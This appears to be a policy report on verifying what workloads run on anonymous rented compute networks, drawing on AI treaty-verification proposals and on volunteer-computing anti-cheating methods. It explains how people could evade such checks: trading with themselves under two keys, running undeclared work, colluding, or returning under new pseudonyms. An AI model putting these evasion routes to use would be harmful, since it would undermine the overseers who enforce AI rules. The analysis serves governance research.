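# Verifying what workload runs on anonymous rented compute in permissionless networks

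## How a job reaches an anonymous machine

A permissionless compute network lets anyone buy or sell processor time without a gatekeeper's approval. The customer specifies and pays for a job, which the provider runs on hardware it supplies. Either or both may use a pseudonym.

AI governance has tended to start with large data centres because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains, big clusters are easy to detect and only a few organisations own them. Neither is true of these networks, which pool strangers' machines. If a law or treaty banned training or serving a certain model, an overseer, such as a regulator or treaty inspector, would want to confirm that machines rented out under pseudonyms were not doing it. The networks already have tools for checking strangers' work, but they built them for customers who want to know that they got what they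 paid for. Whether the same tools can help an overseer depends first on what happens to an ordinary job and who sees it happen.

### Some vocabulary

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training searches for good weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a finished model, usually to fit it to a particular task. Inference is running a model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question. A language model takes in and produces text in fragments called tokens.

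All of this is arithmetic, and most of it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A single calculation on numbers with decimal points, such as multiplying two of them, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Several regulatory frameworks propose thresholds in FLOP as a rough proxy for what a model can do.

The other terms come from cryptography. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A digital signature is a value attached to a message that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A public key therefore identifies a party well enough to do business with them, even without a name.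 A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A party publishes the hash of the data mixed with some random characters, and can later disclose the data and the characters to prove that nothing has changed.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of and extend, block by block, under shared rules. Compute markets use one for payment because the customer and provider may be strangers with no bank, court or country in common. Software on the ledger can take the customer's money in advance and release it to the provider under conditions that both accepted, and neither has to learn who the other is. A market can also work without a blockchain, and *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) treats blockchains as optional, to be adopted only where they make settlement easier to enforce.

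### From order to payment

Lin and Zhang propose a market for inference with three roles besides the customer and the provider: a gateway that matches jobs to machines, an auditor that checks some of the work, and a settler that releases the money. One operator may hold all three roles at first.

Before any order arrives, a provider signs a quote listing its class of hardware, the models it can run, the hours it is available and its price, and the gateway tests the machine on questions with known answers. A customer who wants a batch of documents summarised, for example, then names a model, a deadline and a price cap, and states whether outside machines may read the documents. The gateway chooses a provider, partly by which machines already have the model loaded. It then signs what Lin and Zhang call a job envelope, which contains the hash of the model's weights, the software versions, the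 price and a commitment to the input. The customer and provider each keep a copy, so the gateway cannot change the terms later without being noticed.

The provider runs the model and returns the summaries with a signed statement of completion. The gateway and provider then both sign a receipt that links the job, the hash of the output, the amount of use and the sum due. If the gateway refuses to sign, the provider can open a dispute with the envelope and the completion statement as evidence. Once the receipt is in the log, a random draw decides whether an auditor will examine the job. Meanwhile, a confirmation window runs, and the settler releases the payment when it ends if nobody objects. Lin and Zhang note that the signatures establish only that both sides acknowledge the transaction, so checking whether the provider ran the agreed computation depends on the audit.

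The provider, the customer and outsiders each see different parts of a job. The provider can read the prompts, so Lin and Zhang would send outside machines only jobs whose customers have consented to it. The customer sees the answer and the bill, but knows the hardware only from the provider's quote and the gateway's tests. A home machine connects outward to a relay that forwards its traffic, and its owner appears in the records as a public key. That key identifies very little, since anyone can generate a new one. The public log contains commitments, receipts and accounts, but no prompts or outputs. Outsiders can learn from it how much a key earned, but not who holds the key or what else the machine did that day.

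### Volunteer computing

People were sending jobs to strangers' computers before any of these markets existed, at first without payment. SETI@home, a search for artificial radio signals from space, launched in May 1999 and soon had more than a million volunteers, according to co-founder David Anderson's *A brief history of BOINC* (2022). Volunteers installed a program that fetched jobs from a central server and processed them, as *SETI@home* (2025) describes. Each job was a batch of telescope data that a computer could analyse independently of the others. The project stopped in 2020. Its team has since published the results, which include 12 billion notable signals and 100 candidates for a closer look, according to heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*.

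Anderson later wrote BOINC, general-purpose software that separates distributing jobs from the science inside them. About 50 projects have used it. By his account, it has declined since around 2007, from perhaps 700,000 computers to 60,000. Developers still work on it, and Open Hub, which tracks open-source software, counted 1,388 code changes by 33 contributors in the year to 13 November 2026. Folding@home, a separate protein-simulation project, used some 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, and was the first pool of computers to pass 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. It still runs, and Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports new work on cancer and Ebola after a year of upheaval in US research funding.

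In volunteer computing, only the provider is a stranger. The customer is an identifiable research group, so an overseer who wondered what the SETI@home machines were doing could have started by asking Berkeley. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay from a company that builds decentralised training networks, notes that some SETI@home participants cheated, and volunteer projects had to develop ways of catching wrong results, whether dishonest or accidental. This counts against Lin and Zhang's argument that volunteers had no motive to cheat because they earned nothing.

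### Markets for whole machines

On Akash Network, a market for computing capacity, the customer rents a machine and decides what to run on it. The customer writes a file listing the containers to run (a container packages a program with everything it needs), the processors and memory they require, a maximum price and any location preferences. A deposit then goes into escrow on the blockchain, opening an order that stays open for about five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* describes how the provider's software watches the blockchain for new orders, compares each one with its free resources, calculates a price and bids. Bids typically arrive within two minutes. The customer accepts one, which creates a lease, and sends the full configuration, called a manifest, directly to the provider instead of through the blockchain.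 The provider then downloads the containers and starts them.

From then on, the provider earns the agreed price with every new block, about once every six seconds, until one side closes the lease or the escrow account runs out of money. In one of the documentation's examples, this comes to 6 credits an hour, or about six dollars. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that the escrow account is needed because moving money between two parties at every block would be too slow and too risky. The customer pays for the machine to stay available, and what it computes is up to the customer, so there is no result for anyone to inspect before the provider is paid.

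This makes whole-machine rental the most difficult of the four settings for an overseer. The ledger lists both parties as addresses. A customer who buys credits by card presumably leaves a record with the card company, but Akash also lets customers obtain credits by converting its own coin. The ledger records the order and its list of containers, but a container's name does not guarantee its contents. The customer can also switch to another version of the container or change its start-up command during a lease. The provider then receives a new manifest and the blockchain records a new hash, which commits the customer to a file that the overseer has not seen. Providers can have "audited attributes", signed statements that customers use to filter providers, but anyone on the network can issue one, so its reliability depends on the signer.

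Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reported in November that holders of Akash's coin had voted overwhelmingly to move the market to Solana, a general-purpose blockchain. The documented steps describe the older system, which uses Akash's own blockchain.

### Networks that sell answers

On other networks, the customer names a model, sends a prompt and gets text back. The network chooses which machine does the work, and the customer has no direct access to it. Akash Network offers this type of service through AkashML, which sells inference from open models such as Llama and Qwen on top of Akash's compute market.

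BeeNet, which Lin and Zhang present as an early, partial instance of their own design, was live in October 2026. It issues no cryptocurrency, holds earnings for seven days and passes 70% of the price to the machine's owner. At its published prices, an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. Lin and Zhang calculate that a 350-watt card would use 7.8 cents of electricity to produce those tokens if it answered one request at a time, and 1.9 cents if it handled enough requests together to quadruple its output. An owner's income therefore depends on the gateway concentrating demand on machines that already have the right model loaded.

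Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests, and all of them succeeded. But every response carried the same hardware label, so, as they concede, they learned nothing from the test about machines that independent owners supply. They also could not verify how the system works internally. Most of what outsiders know about BeeNet comes from its operator. Customers are similarly limited, since they receive the text of each answer but cannot see which machine or model weights produced it.

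### Networks that train one model together

In joint training, all the machines work on a single job, and each depends on what the others have done. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term "decentralised training" for runs on hardware that a community contributes without a central coordinator, which excludes runs that a company spreads over its own data centres. Communication was always the obstacle to decentralised training, because conventional methods exchange enormous amounts of data at every step, but newer methods exchange far less.

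*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose participants contribute computing power to AI tasks. Each peer downloads its share of the training text, trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps, and subtracts the new weights from the old. It compresses the difference more than 146-fold and uploads it to online storage that the other participants can read. A validator scores each upload by testing, on small samples of data, whether it improves the model. The validator selects the best uploads, and every peer applies their average to its own copy. The scores also determine the peers' rewards. Lidin and colleagues kept no list of approved participants, but they expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs, which rules out most home setups.

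In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Pluralis, split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages. Each of the 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, held only one stage. Other participants, who need no GPU, routed batches of text through the stages and back. Avraham and colleagues claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This is more accurate for the contributors than for Pluralis, whose own servers save checkpoints (copies of the weights at some point in training).

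Both teams conducted these two runs in public, so an overseer would not have to guess what the machines were computing. It is harder to say who the contributors were. Both runs also had a centre. In Agora, a single component, the Authorizer, admits every machine, verifies its software package and assigns it to a stage. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, has since left Bittensor, and in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* its founder, Samuel Dare, accuses a Bittensor co-founder of asserting personal authority over a network that supposedly has no owner. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and neither of these is a clear exception.

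## What a check would have to establish

The Covenant-72B and Agora runs illustrate that a network can establish one fact about a job, such as what it computes, without establishing another, such as who owns the machines. An overseer has four questions to answer, and each is easier to discuss as a claim that someone might try to prove.

The correctness claim is that the provider executed the agreed job as specified. For example, if a customer paid for summaries from a particular model, that model produced them. The permission claim is that the job is not a restricted workload, meaning one that trains or serves a model that a law, licence or agreement forbids or places conditions on. The completeness claim is that the hardware ran no undeclared work. The identity claim is that a pseudonym corresponds to a particular machine, place or person.

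Customers mostly care about correctness. Someone who orders summaries, for example, already knows what the job is, has no reason to care what else the machine runs, and needs to know the provider only well enough to withhold payment. An overseer cares about permission and completeness, but often cannot establish either without also establishing correctness and the provider's identity.

### Whom the checks protect

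The networks' checks serve the customer. Neither Lin and Zhang's auditor nor Covenant-72B's validator has to find out whether anyone was allowed to run the job. Confidential computing, a hardware feature that isolates a job from the machine's operator, usually serves the customer too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, discusses it at length as a tool for overseers but notes that it is more commonly used to run computations in the cloud without exposing them to the cloud provider.

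These arrangements work because the customer and the provider want different things, which an overseer cannot count on. Research on verifying compliance with AI rules usually assumes a "prover" who wants to appear compliant and a "verifier" who wants to find out whether the prover is. In a rental market, the customer and the provider may both be on the prover's side. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude.

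Baker and colleagues raise the related problem of whether to blame a cloud provider or its customer for a violation. They suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a report points to the customer and a provider that stays silent may implicate itself. This could work for a company with an address and contracts to lose, but it is much weaker against a provider the overseer knows only by a public key.

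Anonymity also weakens deterrence. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if the cheating can stay hidden. Such an adversary is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If an overseer catches one violation in a hundred and a violation is worth $10,000 to the violator, the penalty has to exceed $1 million. A government caught breaking a treaty might well lose more than that, but a pseudonymous provider loses only its stake (the deposit or withheld earnings it forfeits) and can come back with a new key.

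### Three test cases

Suppose a treaty forbids training a certain model, and a customer orders that training run. The provider executes it as specified and supplies a valid proof. The proof shows that the run matched its specification, so the correctness claim is true, but the permission claim is false because the treaty forbids the run. An overseer with access to the specification could use the proof to rule out the excuse that the machine was doing something else. But an overseer who learns only that the proof is valid cannot tell whether the run was allowed.

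If one person holds both the customer's key and the provider's, the order, receipt and payment all look normal, although the money only moves between that person's own accounts, less any fee. Checks that depend on a dissatisfied customer fail, because if the person labels a forbidden job as a batch of summaries, nobody will complain that the summaries never arrived. A random audit could still expose the mismatch if the auditor repeats the computation, but a whole-machine rental has no agreed result to reproduce. Falsely presenting one person as two parties therefore also undermines the evidence that the computation was correct.

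The owner of a machine can use it without going through a market. Owners would have reason to trade with themselves mainly if the records served as an alibi, so an overseer should be wary of treating a market's ledger as evidence of what the machines ran.

In the remaining case, a machine runs one job as declared and is free for the rest of the day. Suppose the job takes an hour, the result is correct, the model is permitted, and an inspector has met the owner and seen the machine. The other 23 hours are still unexplained, and a thousand such machines would leave 23,000 machine-hours unexplained every day. Stricter checks on the declared hour would not account for that time.

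Completeness is hard to establish because it is a claim about what did not happen. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring large training runs, proposes showing that a forbidden run did not take place partly by proving which runs did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the bookkeeping this requires, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks it, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. This argument needs a trustworthy figure for total capacity. In a permissionless network, one machine can appear under two keys, take jobs from two markets or work for its owner without appearing in any record, so the verifier does not know what the declared hours should add up to.

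### What "restricted" can mean

The permission claim depends on the rule, and current laws rely heavily on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which does not mean a hardware provider.) The developer may argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access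 to the market and imposing fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 as enacted, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

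A training run above either threshold can be lawful if the developer meets the conditions, so an overseer would need to see filings as well as computations. In the EU, the duties also depend on whether somebody places the model on the Union market, which an overseer could not determine from any record of the training run.

The figures may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold, which tens of models would probably exceed within months. The Commission had not committed to an update. A study for the EU by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommends regular reviews and discusses when a regulator can be reasonably certain that a model has exceeded a threshold.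 California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

That would be hard on rented machines, because a compute threshold applies to the whole history of a model and no single machine holds that history. A provider that contributes a week of work to a training run can prove what it did that week without knowing whether the total will pass 10<sup>25</sup>. The overseer would have to add up the work of every machine, including any earlier training behind the weights that the run started from. Scher and Thiergart meet the same problem in data centres. They would like to exclude sites too small for a large run, but several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry one out together through distributed training. The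 record of an inference job is even less useful, since the work of answering a prompt reveals little about how much work went into training the model.

Fine-tuning complicates the count further. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two fine-tuning jobs of the same size could therefore have different legal consequences, depending on the training compute of the model each started from.

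#### Listed weights

An agreement could instead name particular models by the hashes of their weights. Lin and Zhang's job envelope already contains such a hash, so an overseer could compare it with a list, although someone would still have to check that the provider ran that file. A match would identify the model exactly, but even light fine-tuning changes the hash while leaving most of the model's abilities in place, so a mismatch would establish very little.

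A list of forbidden hashes is weak for this reason. A list of approved hashes is stronger because anything missing from it is suspect by default. Cankaya includes such a list among the rules that a future agreement might contain. Under this rule, every system would need approval before deployment, and developers would have to give an independent body cryptographic commitments to all their checkpoints. The burden would fall on honest users, who would need approval for each fine-tuned copy. Shavit regards copied weights as a separate problem. Once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, which the proposed monitoring does not cover.

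#### Dangerous capabilities

Many of these rules are concerned with what a model can do, and they use compute and hashes as proxies for that. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. But the definition applies only to models above the compute threshold, so California uses compute to decide which models' capabilities to consider.

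Evidence about a model's capabilities has to come from testing the model. Shavit suggests benchmarks, including interactive ones in which the tester fine-tunes the model on a particular task to see what it could become capable of. Scher and Thiergart add that the verifier must also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use, and in 2024 they considered the science of evaluation to be at an early stage. Observing the hardware can't replace testing because, as Shavit notes, training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same machines and differ at most in code and data.

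### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues organise these problems into a framework for international agreements. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute would declare what they have and how they use it. The verifier would have to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something forbidden. For example, a developer might declare a deployment that lacks a required approval and hope nobody notices. Undeclared work can run on machines the verifier knows about or on undeclared machines, which may be a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

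False declarations violate the correctness claim, and accurate declarations of forbidden work violate the permission claim. Both kinds of undeclared work violate the completeness claim; one runs on machines the overseer knows about, and the other on machines it doesn't. The framework has no separate claim about identity, presumably because its authors expect declarations to come from major AI companies and cloud operators. On an anonymous network, someone would first have to work out who should be making declarations.

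Baker and colleagues also argue that such a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. If an overseer catches 99% of false declarations but only 5% of undeclared work, the chance of catching that violator is about 5%. This is a problem for permissionless networks, which put most of their effort into catching providers who misreport a job and very little into finding out what else the machines do. Better proofs of correctness would not improve the odds of detecting undeclared work.

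The framework covers large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Scattered chips count as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. That condition is hard to apply to a rental network, where each owner controls a machine but a customer or the organisers of a joint run decide what it computes. Two of the report's six layers of verification, whistleblower programmes and interviews, depend on staff who might talk, and a person with one graphics card at home has no staff. Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale computing would go unverified because this limits government overreach, though they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if it is not deployed at scale.

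### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya doubts that the totals used in compute accounting can reveal enough. The working paper describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States, China and others. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning legible to humans, report systems during and after training, deploy only approved systems and prevent listed uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. An overseer could learn little about compliance with these rules from a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference. For example, a machine writing fraudulent invoices could run the same approved model for the same number of operations as a machine writing legitimate invoices.

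Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model to be the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and covert training. The evidence would have to identify every forward pass (one run of a model on an input) and show which hardware ran it and when. Cankaya proposes recording the traffic between servers with devices on the network cables, so that a verifier could later examine a random sample.

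This is convincing for the rules in the working paper, but totals are still useful because some rules are about totals. One of Scher and Thiergart's main examples is a cap on training compute, because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. An overseer enforcing such a cap needs a reliable total, which is difficult to get because the overseer still has to rule out hidden work and determine which operations went into the same model. Cankaya is also unsure about the stricter requirement, and asks readers whether identifying every forward pass is "trying too much".

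### Inspection and confidentiality

More informative evidence also exposes more of what the parties want to keep secret. A FLOP total reveals little. Weights, training data, code and prompts would allow an overseer to judge compliance with almost any rule, and Baker and colleagues envisage declarations that include all of them. But developers guard their weights as trade secrets, and prompts may contain third parties' private information. Power consumption and other external signs would reveal less, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to be hard to interpret when a state is trying to disguise its work.

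The usual answer is to let plenty of information into a sealed environment and very little out. Baker and colleagues describe one version in which both sides approve a program in advance, isolated hardware runs it on the confidential data, and the verifier learns only whether the model passed. The test questions remain a problem, because a developer who can read them may prepare the model to pass, and one who can't has to trust that they won't extract secrets. Restricting the output to "pass" or "fail" reduces the risk of extraction, since so little information can leave. In Cankaya's design, the verifier would receive only signed hashes of the recorded traffic. The prover would keep the originals and, when challenged, enter a random selection of them into a secure environment inside the monitored facility.

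All of this assumes that the hardware is in a facility. Cankaya treats access controls, guards and wiring inspections as prerequisites, and expects continuous physical monitoring while the system is in use. Few people would accept that for a computer at home. Shavit argues that enforcing rules on every small model in hardware would mean policing how citizens use their personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit limits the monitoring to specialised data-centre chips, but permissionless networks also run on consumer graphics cards.

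A provider on a rental network who can see a job can report it to the overseer, as Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies to do. Confidential computing hides the job from the provider, so only the customer knows what the machine is running, unless the hardware also issues an attestation (a signed statement about the software it has loaded) and the overseer can tell from it whether the job is allowed.

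## Replication, test tasks and reputation in volunteer computing

Volunteer projects had to check strangers' work without special hardware or deposits they could seize. *Einstein@Home*, for example, uses volunteers' computers to search telescope data for pulsars. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes the participants as "anonymous and unaccountable". BOINC, the software behind most such projects, treats everything except the project's own servers as unreliable and possibly malicious. It therefore checks the results that machines return and does not inspect the machines themselves.

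### Cheating for rank

In July 1999, a Russian team rose quickly to the top of the rankings at distributed.net, whose volunteers were searching for an encryption key by trying every possibility. The team claimed to check keys more than 200 times faster than a good PC of the time (Patrizio, 1999, *CPU Contests No Trivial Pursuits*). That speed made the staff suspicious, though a smaller exaggeration might have gone unnoticed. They found that the team had altered its software to fetch blocks of keys and immediately report them as searched. The team gained only a brief first place, but if one of those blocks had contained the right key, the false report would have ruined the whole search.

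SETI@home's volunteers also competed for places on a public ranking, and some falsified results to climb it. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reported that cheats had apparently tampered with fewer than 1% of work units, but Anderson estimated that in some months half of the project's resources went into catching them. The project cancelled cheats' accounts, although they could open new ones. It also began processing each piece of data several times and comparing the results. Neowin's *SETI@home to investigate "cheating"*, published while BOINC was still in development, reported that Anderson had acknowledged a recent increase in cheating and promised that BOINC would be "cheat resistant".

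The team's retrospective, *SETI@home*, also attributes wrong results to overclocked or overheated hardware and to software bugs.

### Running each job twice

BOINC's basic method is replication. The server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if their results agree (Anderson, *BOINC*, 2019). If they don't, it sends the job to a third, and so on. Each project sets a quorum, the number of completed results the server needs before it compares them. If a strict majority of those results match, the server adopts one of them as the correct answer. It replaces copies that crash or miss their deadline, and abandons the job if too many results come back without agreement. Volunteers earn credit, an estimate of the number of operations they performed, only for results that pass.

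Computers that run the same job correctly can return slightly different results because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently. SETI@home therefore treated two reported frequencies as equal if they were within 0.1 Hz of each other. Such a tolerance works for calculations where small differences stay small, but in most physical simulations they grow. For those simulations, BOINC sorts computers into groups whose members produce identical results and sends every copy of a job to the same group. A coarse grouping uses the operating system and the processor's manufacturer, and a finer one adds the processor model. Projects can also require every copy to use the same version of the program, since CPU and GPU versions may give valid results that can't be compared.

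Replication is a weak check when most jobs have the same answer. A volunteer testing whether large numbers are prime could skip the work, report "not prime" every time and usually match the other volunteer. Anderson proposes making the program also return intermediate values from the calculation, which a cheat can't guess.

In *Volunteer Computing*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Sarmenta (2001) calculates how much voting of this kind reduces errors. Suppose that 20% of results are false and, pessimistically, that false results always match each other. If the server accepts the first answer that two computers agree on, about 10% of accepted answers are still wrong. Waiting for six matching results leaves more than 1% wrong. If only 1% of results are false, requiring two matching results reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Voting therefore works well only when cheating is rare, and it at least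 doubles the work.

### Relying on a good record

Most volunteers' computers consistently return correct results, so running every job twice to check it wastes a lot of capacity. BOINC's adaptive replication counts how many consecutive results from each computer have passed the check. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count rises. The server keeps a separate count for each version of a program, because a machine may be reliable on its main processor but faulty on its graphics card. Anderson reports that the method reduces the total work from double to almost the original amount, and can keep errors low even when some volunteers are malicious.

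Reputation systems use a volunteer's past conduct to predict future conduct, which works better for faulty hardware than for a saboteur who waits before cheating. In his thesis, Sarmenta notes that a saboteur might return good results to gain the server's trust and then start cheating. He suggests, as one defence, giving a volunteer's later results less weight than the earlier ones.

### Spot checks

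Sarmenta's own proposal, spot-checking, gives each volunteer an occasional task whose correct answer the project already knows or will verify. If a volunteer gets one wrong, the project discards every result they have submitted so far in that batch of work and bars them if it can. Spot checks add much less work than voting. Total work rises by about 11% if one task in ten is a check, and by about 1% if one in a hundred is.

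Suppose a project secretly checks 1% of tasks and a volunteer falsifies 300. Each false result has a 99% chance of escaping detection, so the project catches the volunteer with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If the checks look like ordinary tasks, this probability is almost the same whether the 300 false results are the volunteer's entire output or a tenth of it. A volunteer who falsifies only 30 tasks has a 74% chance of escaping detection.

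Discarding all of a volunteer's results after one failed check limits the damage from both. A volunteer who falsifies 300 tasks gets about 15 false results accepted on average, because the project usually discards them all. The average is about 22 for a volunteer who falsifies 30 tasks, and it peaks at about 37 for one who falsifies around 100. Sarmenta proves that this maximum depends only on the rate of checking, so the same number of errors makes up a smaller share of the results in a longer batch. A project that can't tolerate any errors would still need another safeguard.

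### Planted answers

Spot checks also work poorly for searches. When a volunteer tests a block of encryption keys, the correct result is almost always "not found", so a cheat who reports that without doing any work will pass almost any check. Sarmenta notes that only a task with a known positive answer would expose this cheat, and that a project has few such tasks, if any.

Golle and Mironov (2001) solved this in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* by having the project plant a few fake hits, called ringers, in a block of data before sending it out. In Zandonella's (2001) example of a key search, participants don't know how many fake keys are in their block, so they must try every key to be sure of reporting them all. If a ringer is missing from the report, the project knows that the participant skipped part of the work.

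Golle and Mironov had commercial projects in mind, where payment gives participants more reason to cheat. Anderson told Biersdorfer that ringers would confirm that a volunteer's computer had done all its work, but not that the answer it returned was correct. SETI@home was at least as concerned about whether answers were correct, and had enough volunteers to send the same data to several of them. For projects without spare volunteers, Golle and Stuart Stubblebine proposed assigning most tasks once and some twice or more, so that participants could never tell when it was safe to cheat.

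### Sarmenta's credibility formula

Sarmenta combines voting and spot checks in what the thesis calls credibility-based fault tolerance. The server estimates the probability that each result is correct, and accepts the result only when this probability reaches a chosen threshold. A volunteer's credibility depends on *k*, the number of spot checks passed so far, and on *f*, the largest share of volunteers that the project is prepared to assume are saboteurs. If the project can permanently bar anyone it catches, the formula is:

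credibility = 1 − *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *k* × *e*)

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. To derive it, Sarmenta considers a saboteur who falsifies some fraction *s* of their results and so passes *k* checks with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This gives the chance that a volunteer with a clean record will return a false result. The project doesn't know *s*, so the formula allows for the value that makes this chance as high as possible.

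If the project assumes that up to 20% of volunteers are saboteurs, a newcomer has a credibility of 80%. Passing 6 checks raises it to 98.5%, and passing 92 raises it to 99.9%. If the project can't bar cheats, Sarmenta uses the more cautious estimate 1 − *f*/*k*, where *f* is the assumed fraction of saboteurs and *k* is the number of checks passed. A volunteer then needs to pass 200 checks to reach 99.9%.

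At a checking rate of 1%, 92 checks would take about 9,200 tasks, so few volunteers would reach a high threshold alone. The server therefore also counts agreement between volunteers. If two volunteers with credibilities *a* and *b* return the same result, the probability that it is correct is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)), which is 94% for two newcomers at 80%. The server keeps sending out copies of the task until one answer reaches the threshold. In one of Sarmenta's examples, which uses the cautious estimate, two volunteers who have passed 6 and 125 checks agree, and a third who has passed 3 disagrees. The shared answer scores 99.92%, and the server accepts it.

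Sarmenta tested the method on 200 simulated workers in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. When 20% of the workers were saboteurs and the project could bar them, reaching an error rate of one in a million took about three times the original work. Sarmenta calculated that ordinary majority voting would have taken more than 32 times the original work.

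### Collusion and new names

These figures assume that saboteurs decide independently when to cheat, although Sarmenta allows their false answers to match. Suppose a colluding group controls 20% of the machines and the server assigns two copies of each job at random. Both copies will go to the group 4% of the time. If its members cheated only on those jobs, the server would receive matching answers and not detect the cheating, and the members' records would improve. Adaptive replication would then check them less often.

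Watanabe, Fukushi and Horiguchi (2009) proposed a mechanism to resist collusion because they considered voting "powerless" against some malicious volunteers. BOINC avoids sending two copies of a job to the same volunteer, but it identifies volunteers by account, so one person with several accounts counts as several volunteers. Test tasks, whose answers the project has computed itself, offer better protection because they don't depend on another volunteer's honesty. They lose their value if colluders can recognise them by sharing information.

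Returning under a new name weakens spot checks even more. Suppose the volunteer who falsified 300 tasks had instead used 300 names and falsified one task under each. The project would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one name, but it would discard only the one result from each name it caught. On average, 297 of the 300 false results would survive, compared with about 15 under one name. Sarmenta concedes that spot checks become "practically useless" if a saboteur can keep doing this.

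Sarmenta also found no good way to keep cheats out. In 2001, opening an email account took only minutes, and many people's internet addresses changed every time they dialled up. Demanding a home address and telephone number would have driven away honest volunteers as well as cheats. Making newcomers wait for the next batch would remove the advantage of a new name but leave honest machines idle if batches were long.

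Credibility scores help because a new name starts with a low one. In Sarmenta's simulations, a version that used votes as spot checks kept errors below one in a million without barring anyone, and took about two and a half times the original work. But this result also assumed that saboteurs made up 20% of the workers, and Sarmenta offers no guarantee if the true share is higher than the project assumes. An attacker can raise that share by posing as many workers, which is called a Sybil attack. Paid markets therefore try to make each name cost money, usually through deposits or withheld earnings.

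### What an overseer could learn

All of this evidence supports the correctness claim, but it concerns the result more than the process. SETI@home let volunteers write and run their own versions of its program, many faster than the official one, and accepted their results if they matched. A match is good evidence that the answer is right, but it doesn't show which program produced it.

In volunteer computing, the project writes the job, so it doesn't need to check whether the job is permitted. BOINC requires each project to sign its program files, which lets volunteers check whose program they are running. Anderson recommends keeping the signing key on a computer that never connects to a network, so that an intruder on the project's server can't send malware to volunteers. Replication doesn't show whether a job is forbidden or permitted. An overseer couldn't easily use planted test tasks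 either, because only the party that sets the work can insert them, and on a whole-machine rental that party is the customer.

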